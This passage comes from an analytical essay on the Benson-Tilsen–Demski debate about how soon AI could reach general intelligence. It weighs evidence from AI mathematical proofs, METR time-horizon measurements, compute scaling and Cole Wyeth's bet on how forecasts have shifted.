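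The other study, the BabyLM Challenge, is a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, with limits of 10 million or 100 million words. Demski used to think that LLMs need so much data because their design can't represent human concepts, so they have to memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule. He changed his mind when entrants reached about the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the design and going over the data more times. Benson-Tilsen asked, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski answered that GPT-2's level was about what you'd expect on such small budgets, and that a larger effort might plausibly reach GPT-4's.

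Demski is justified in dropping his old theory, which predicted that even GPT-2's command of language could not be learned from so little data. But going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is a big extrapolation, and BabyLM mostly tests how well models handle language, not whether they form concepts.

The third prediction seems to have held so far, as no developer appears to have matched a flagship model of mid-2025 on 300 times less data. Benson-Tilsen later thought that he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. He had in mind a model that learns from ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads a book a week for 30 years reads about 1,560 books, or 156 million words if each has 100,000. Ten times that is about 1.6 billion words, and a training set of ten trillion words is more than 6,000 times larger. A model could therefore disprove the prediction as he wrote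 it and still use about 20 times more data than he had in mind. He calls data efficiency "kind of a sideline" and says that success at it would shorten his timelines only somewhat.

### AlphaEvolve and the first Erdős problems

A commenter on the dialogue was surprised that neither man had mentioned AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, keeps the good ones and repeats. It found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications than any previous method, and it made part of the software that trains Google's models 23% faster.

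Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of AlphaEvolve's improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness". The commenter didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen lost interest. He expected plenty of gains wherever there was algebra to work through, but thought they were little evidence about general intelligence. He would count coming up with mathematical concepts as a fairly strong sign of it, because a large part of that work isn't algebraic. Demski didn't defend AlphaEvolve either. He thought it showed that LLMs can make brute-force search more efficient, but he also thought nobody knew how far this could go.

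Matrix multiplication gives Benson-Tilsen's distinction some support. Mathematicians use an exponent to describe how the number of operations grows as the matrices get very large. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey with data up to August 2026, reports that the best proved exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.371339 in 2024, and that humans proved every improvement. AI had improved the methods for matrices of particular sizes, where a program can score each attempt, but it hadn't lowered the exponent.

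Benson-Tilsen was later asked whether he had changed his mind now that LLMs were solving Erdős problems. He answered "Very little / hard to evaluate" and said he hadn't examined the results. He said that proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a concept mathematicians find interesting. The results were modest at that stage. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked as open, and reported that it had solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine.

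In the same answer, Benson-Tilsen said he'd find it "surprising / alarming / confusing" if mathematicians started reading lots of concepts directly out of LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory. But he added that it wouldn't be mind-blowing if this too turned out to be a "somewhat poor category", because a system could find some interesting concepts without getting much closer to general intelligence. Demski was worried about this kind of revision. It's fair for Benson-Tilsen to doubt his own test, but a test he may discard after a system passes it is a much weaker defense against the god-of-the-gaps charge.

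### The proofs of 2026

Results since then have been far more impressive. The first came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that, for *n* points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements where the number of such pairs grows like *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

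The AI's proof was a very good combination of existing ideas and tools. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old Erdős conjecture, about how quickly sums and products of a set of numbers must grow. This comes closer to Benson-Tilsen's alarming case, because people took something from an AI's proof and built on it. But they took a way of applying known tools, and this is one example rather than "lots of concepts".

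The result also challenges a rule of thumb from the dialogue. Benson-Tilsen says that what an AI does can have at most two of three properties: being interesting, being superhuman, and being general, in the sense of reflecting understanding that applies across different fields. The unit distance proof is interesting and superhuman. It also applies ideas from one field of mathematics to another, which looks like at least a limited kind of generality.

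In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. Alberto Romero reports that Terence Tao studied the counterexample and judged it "highly unlikely" that brute force had located it, which makes the result hard to attribute to improved search. The following month, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, and that it had failed on other major problems. AI has since solved several of the most famous ones, so his last point is out of date. The rest may be too, but we can't determine that from proofs of conjectures that people had already posed.

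The clearest expert verdict is on the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI announced in October with 376 other results. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the important zeros of a certain function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Under the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they need only stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the model partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

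That verdict helps both men's arguments. Benson-Tilsen can point out that even a proof this important contained no new concept. But Demski's short timeline depends heavily on how far a system can get by combining what people already know, and that turned out to be much further than experts thought. If mathematicians can be this wrong about which problems need new concepts, forecasters should be less sure that building superintelligence needs them.

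AI then proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

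It isn't clear whether the proof contains new concepts. Its millions of lines could be an enormous calculation with familiar ideas, or they could contain a powerful new concept that nobody has picked out yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts are working on this question. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne.

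In October, AI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves concentrate, and in November it proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. People had supplied both questions and the concepts needed to state them. Mathematicians will have to analyze the proofs, as they did the quasi-Riemann proof, to learn whether they contain new concepts. Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Demski seems to have commented publicly on any of the results from May onwards.

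### What is left of the first two predictions

The prediction that LLMs wouldn't do insightful science on their own has failed in mathematics, on any ordinary reading of "insightful". Benson-Tilsen could say that real insight requires new concepts, but then the second prediction adds nothing to the first. Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. The survey of discovery rates found that people were reporting software vulnerabilities much faster in 2026. For example, it counted 36 in the widely used program cURL by late June, compared with 9 in all of 2025. It found no clear acceleration up to August in any of seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. It also notes that most science has no single number to track, so slower or less measurable progress could easily go unnoticed.

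The first prediction still holds, since nobody has pointed to many interesting concepts that an LLM came up with by itself. But this lack of examples is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, because it depends on what mathematicians can understand. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and that the recent AI proofs haven't. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but a model could form concepts that no human has managed to extract, and it would then fail Benson-Tilsen's test despite having the ability he fears.

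He has suggested an experiment that avoids this problem. You would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data but keep the material on ordinary momentum and rotation, then test whether the model could answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think. People could easily recognise the concept because it is already known, but the model couldn't have copied it. He says that training a model this way would be very expensive.

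## Could AI with little creativity still bring superintelligence by 2030?

Demski has another argument for short timelines, in which people supply the new concepts and AI does the rest of the work. He thinks AI research has always suffered from a "massive idea-to-implementation bottleneck". His example is cognitive architecture, which means designing a whole mind from parts such as memory and planning. A professor in that field may have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. Demski asks what happens if AI cuts the 30 years to a few weeks. Researchers could try every untested idea in the field and quickly learn which ones worked, which should make their next ideas better.

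He also thinks old papers contain a lot of unused value, because researchers have published useful ideas separately for more than 50 years and nobody has combined them all in one system. If the best models in three years can't innovate at all, but can search all existing research and write the best code anyone knows how to write for a given problem, Demski would still expect "a rapid explosion of capabilities".

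Near the end, he qualified this by saying that AI with no creativity might not start a wave of innovation, depending on what "creative" means. His view may therefore require models to have a little creativity.

### How much faster could research go?

Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the research that leads to general intelligence, but he doesn't think a large speedup is likely, where "large" means roughly a factor of two or more. He argues that the important ideas take "deep context and long struggle", so people with ten times as much spare time won't have ten times as many of them. He also thinks that OpenAI and its competitors are mostly working on things that don't lead to general intelligence, so doing that work three times faster wouldn't matter much.

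To quantify the first objection, suppose researchers alternate between thinking of ideas and implementing them, and AI makes implementation instantaneous. If implementation used to take half their time, they now work twice as fast. If it took 80%, they work five times as fast, and if it took 90%, ten times. A limit of two therefore means that at least half the time goes into thinking that AI can't shorten. For Demski's professor, with decades of implementation for one vision, that share would be much smaller. Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Demski offers evidence on how researchers usually divide their time, and the calculation leaves out Demski's point that quick tests lead to better ideas.

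Even doubling the pace would matter. In the earlier illustration with three missing ideas, it raised the chance of finding them all within five years from 1.4% to 8%. So if Benson-Tilsen wants to keep his estimate near 1%, he has to rely mostly on his other objection, that the companies are speeding up the wrong research. Demski has a partial answer, because easier implementation would also help people with unfashionable ideas. Those people would still need enough computing power to test their ideas.

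### How Demski got from 50% to 30%

Benson-Tilsen hadn't read *AI 2027*, but guessed that he would start to disagree with it at the point where AI begins having ideas good enough to lead to AGI. So Demski tried to describe the next few years in steps that Benson-Tilsen could accept.

Demski first considered what would happen if companies only scaled up their current methods and made small adjustments. He expected models to gain what he calls "conceptual resolution", roughly the amount of detail they can keep straight at once. Image generators in 2025 could draw one or two people well but still produced mangled hands and misplaced limbs in crowd scenes. Similarly, a language model could multiply numbers only up to a certain length without a calculator. Demski expected these limits to keep rising at about the same pace. He also expected models to use tools better and to handle more text at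 once, which would help them avoid getting stuck in loops, as Claude had when playing Pokémon. He said none of these improvements required new abilities to emerge on their own.

Then he asked whether that would be enough to start an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2030, as *AI 2027* claims. Companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years. He expected AI to make such changes more frequent, but at the existing pace people would make only one or two more before AI could greatly increase researchers' productivity. The two changes he counted, RLHF in ChatGPT and RLVR in o1, came 22 months apart. At that interval, the next two would come in July 2026 and May 2028.

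So an intelligence explosion before 2030 would require AI research assistants capable of major innovation. Either one or two more changes of method would have to produce them, or scale alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. Demski wasn't sure that either was plausible, and lowered his estimate from 50% to "something like 30%".

Benson-Tilsen said he still couldn't explain how anyone would get to 30%. He argued that a forecast that short would naturally come from believing both that we're pretty close and that the companies are making the relevant progress, and he hadn't heard good evidence for either. A bridge is much more likely if people are trying to build one, but you can't tell from that alone when they'll finish. He would want some demonstration that the essential parts can work before naming a date so near.

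This is Benson-Tilsen's best argument in the exchange. If the two conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55% for both to hold with a probability of 30%. Demski could answer that they aren't independent, because "close" depends on speed. An advance that would take 20 years at today's pace would take two if research went ten times as fast. But that answer works only if the research that speeds up is the research that's needed, which Benson-Tilsen disputes.

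### Why Demski's odds fall after 2030

Demski thinks that if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in any later year "plummets", mainly because of the cost of increasing computing power. He relies on an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the computing power available for AI. Nesov estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, or about 160-fold in four years. Five years of that growth would multiply it by more than 500. Companies can't keep this up for long, because the next systems would cost trillions of dollars, use too much electricity and take too long to build. Demski expected growth to become difficult after 2028 and to slow sharply by 2030 unless something extreme happened.

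His other reason is that failure would be evidence against the method. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose you're 70% confident that today's approach can produce superintelligence. If it can, you think there's an 80% chance of success by 2030, and if it can't, a 10% chance that somebody gets there some other way. Your overall chance of success by 2030 is 59%, close to Demski's original figure. There are two ways to reach 2030 without superintelligence:

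- The approach works but hasn't succeeded yet: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The approach doesn't work and nobody has found another: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

After a failure, your confidence in the approach should therefore be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 34%. If the next five years were otherwise like the last five, your chance of success would also be about 34%, down from 59%. That's a big drop, but the chance would plummet only with the shortage of money as well.

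Benson-Tilsen couldn't see why Demski's probability was so concentrated. He thought we might need a little more work on algorithms, a fair amount, or a great deal, so he would expect the forecast to spread smoothly across those possibilities. "Why no smear?" he asked. He also asked why someone who thinks we're one big scale-up away should decide in 2030 that it could take decades. Demski answered that the sudden change came from money and talent drying up, while his beliefs about how much computing power is needed would change more gradually.

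This explains a bend in the curve, but Demski's revision makes the bend less sharp. In the invented example, lowering the 80% to 39% brings the overall chance down to 30%. Failure by 2030 then reduces your confidence in the approach from 70% to only 61%, because you didn't expect success that soon. He also gave scale alone at most a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by July 2030. If most of his 30% depends on better training methods and AI that helps find them, a slowdown in spending won't stop all of that progress.

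In mid-2025, another LessWrong commenter reasoned similarly about computing power but forecast a 30% chance of AGI by about 2030, 50% between 2030 and 2045, and 20% later. That implies an average hazard rate (the chance in a given year if it hasn't happened yet) of about 7% before 2030 and 8% over the following 15 years. He expected computing power to grow far more slowly after 2029, but he also allowed for all the work people would have time to do. So a limit on spending doesn't have to mean a sharp drop in the yearly chance of AGI after 2030, as Demski argues.

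### Cole Wyeth's bet

In the comments, Cole Wyeth argued that Benson-Tilsen had focused on the wrong weakness. He said it was hard to settle whether models are creative, but they were obviously terrible at agency, meaning getting things done. Claude made wildly bad decisions when it ran a vending machine business, and no model had beaten Pokémon without people adjusting its software along the way. A superintelligence has to be good at acting in the world, and Wyeth suspected that serious research depends on agency too. He called this his crux and said competent agents would move him to at least 75% on short timelines.

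Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He didn't think good agency would strongly indicate that AI was about to kill everyone, or that poor agency would show we were safe. He expected reinforcement learning to fix many of these failures, and said he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars started working soon, or if AI took over jobs like managing vending machines. He added that old-fashioned chess programs already had enough agency to be very scary. Wyeth replied that chess isn't the real world, which is why there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones. Demski agreed with Benson-Tilsen about reinforcement learning, and thought Claude had done impressively well at Pokémon given that, as far as he knew, nobody had trained it to play such games.

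Another commenter asked Wyeth for a test that bad eyesight or poor motivation wouldn't distort. Wyeth said he'd change his mind if AI could handle realistic software tasks longer than 8 to 16 hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this length as a "time horizon". According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a curve to how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

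Wyeth bet Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, that time horizons on METR's tasks would level off before they reached eight hours. By January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Then METR scored Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Wyeth conceded, and Kokotajlo asked him to donate the money to GiveDirectly. Wyeth also said he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though not mainly because of the bet.

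He lost fairly, but the bet didn't measure most of what he had been complaining about. METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ enormously between kinds of task. They're fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen, partly because models see poorly. At that ratio, a model that can handle eight hours of programming can handle only 5 to 12 minutes of such work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

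Software matters most for Demski's argument because AI needs programming to do research on AI. The result doesn't count against Benson-Tilsen, who never said that agents would stay bad at programming. But if he expects AI to take over more and more jobs without getting much closer to general intelligence, this kind of progress can't do much to change his mind.

### Does faster programming mean faster research?

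Time horizons are only a proxy for the speed-up that the two men had argued about, because a model can do well on METR's tasks and still be little help at work. In 2025 another LessWrong commenter told Kokotajlo that AI might well beat the eight-hour tests within 21 months, but expected that it still couldn't reliably do a software engineer's day of work.

METR's own studies from early 2025 show how large that gap could be. In one, AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and often wrote code that worked but wasn't fit to use, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. In the other, AI tools slowed programmers down. Both studies tested models about a year older than Claude Opus 4.6, so they are weak evidence of how much AI helps now. But they are a good reason not to infer a speed-up directly from a time horizon.

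Even a large speed-up in programming wouldn't settle the argument. Benson-Tilsen was talking about research that leads to general intelligence, and explicitly excluded how fast companies could do "whatever they're currently doing", of which writing code is a good example. Faster programming helps Demski's case only if slow programming was holding back the important research, as it was for the professor with the 30-year vision.

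A test of how well AI chooses experiments would come closer to Benson-Tilsen's claim. Choosing good experiments is a large part of the work Demski expected to leave to people, and it also affects how much researchers get out of scarce computing power. But such a test needs tasks whose results somebody can score. Benson-Tilsen is thinking of ideas that take years to develop and may look useless at first, and a model could choose experiments brilliantly within a familiar problem without ever having such an idea. A more direct test would be to look for a new training method, as important as RLHF or RLVR, that AI had largely thought of itself.

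### How forecasts have moved

Around the end of 2025, before METR scored Claude Opus 4.6, an *AI 2027* co-author told Wyeth that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. It had also been slower, though not dramatically, than even the co-author's own forecast at the time, which had a median of 2028.

Any forecast of this kind depends on how much a speedup on measurable tasks will carry over to everything else. Redwood Research nearly doubled its probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, but only from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Yet it predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, it expected that the tasks would have to be more like hours or days long.

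The gap between those two forecasts supports Benson-Tilsen's view that AI research requires much besides programming. Anyone who expects AI to manage programming jobs that long, but doubts that it will automate AI research two years later, must hold that view too. But Demski's route doesn't require full automation. People would still supply the ideas, and AI could often build whatever they could specify and check.
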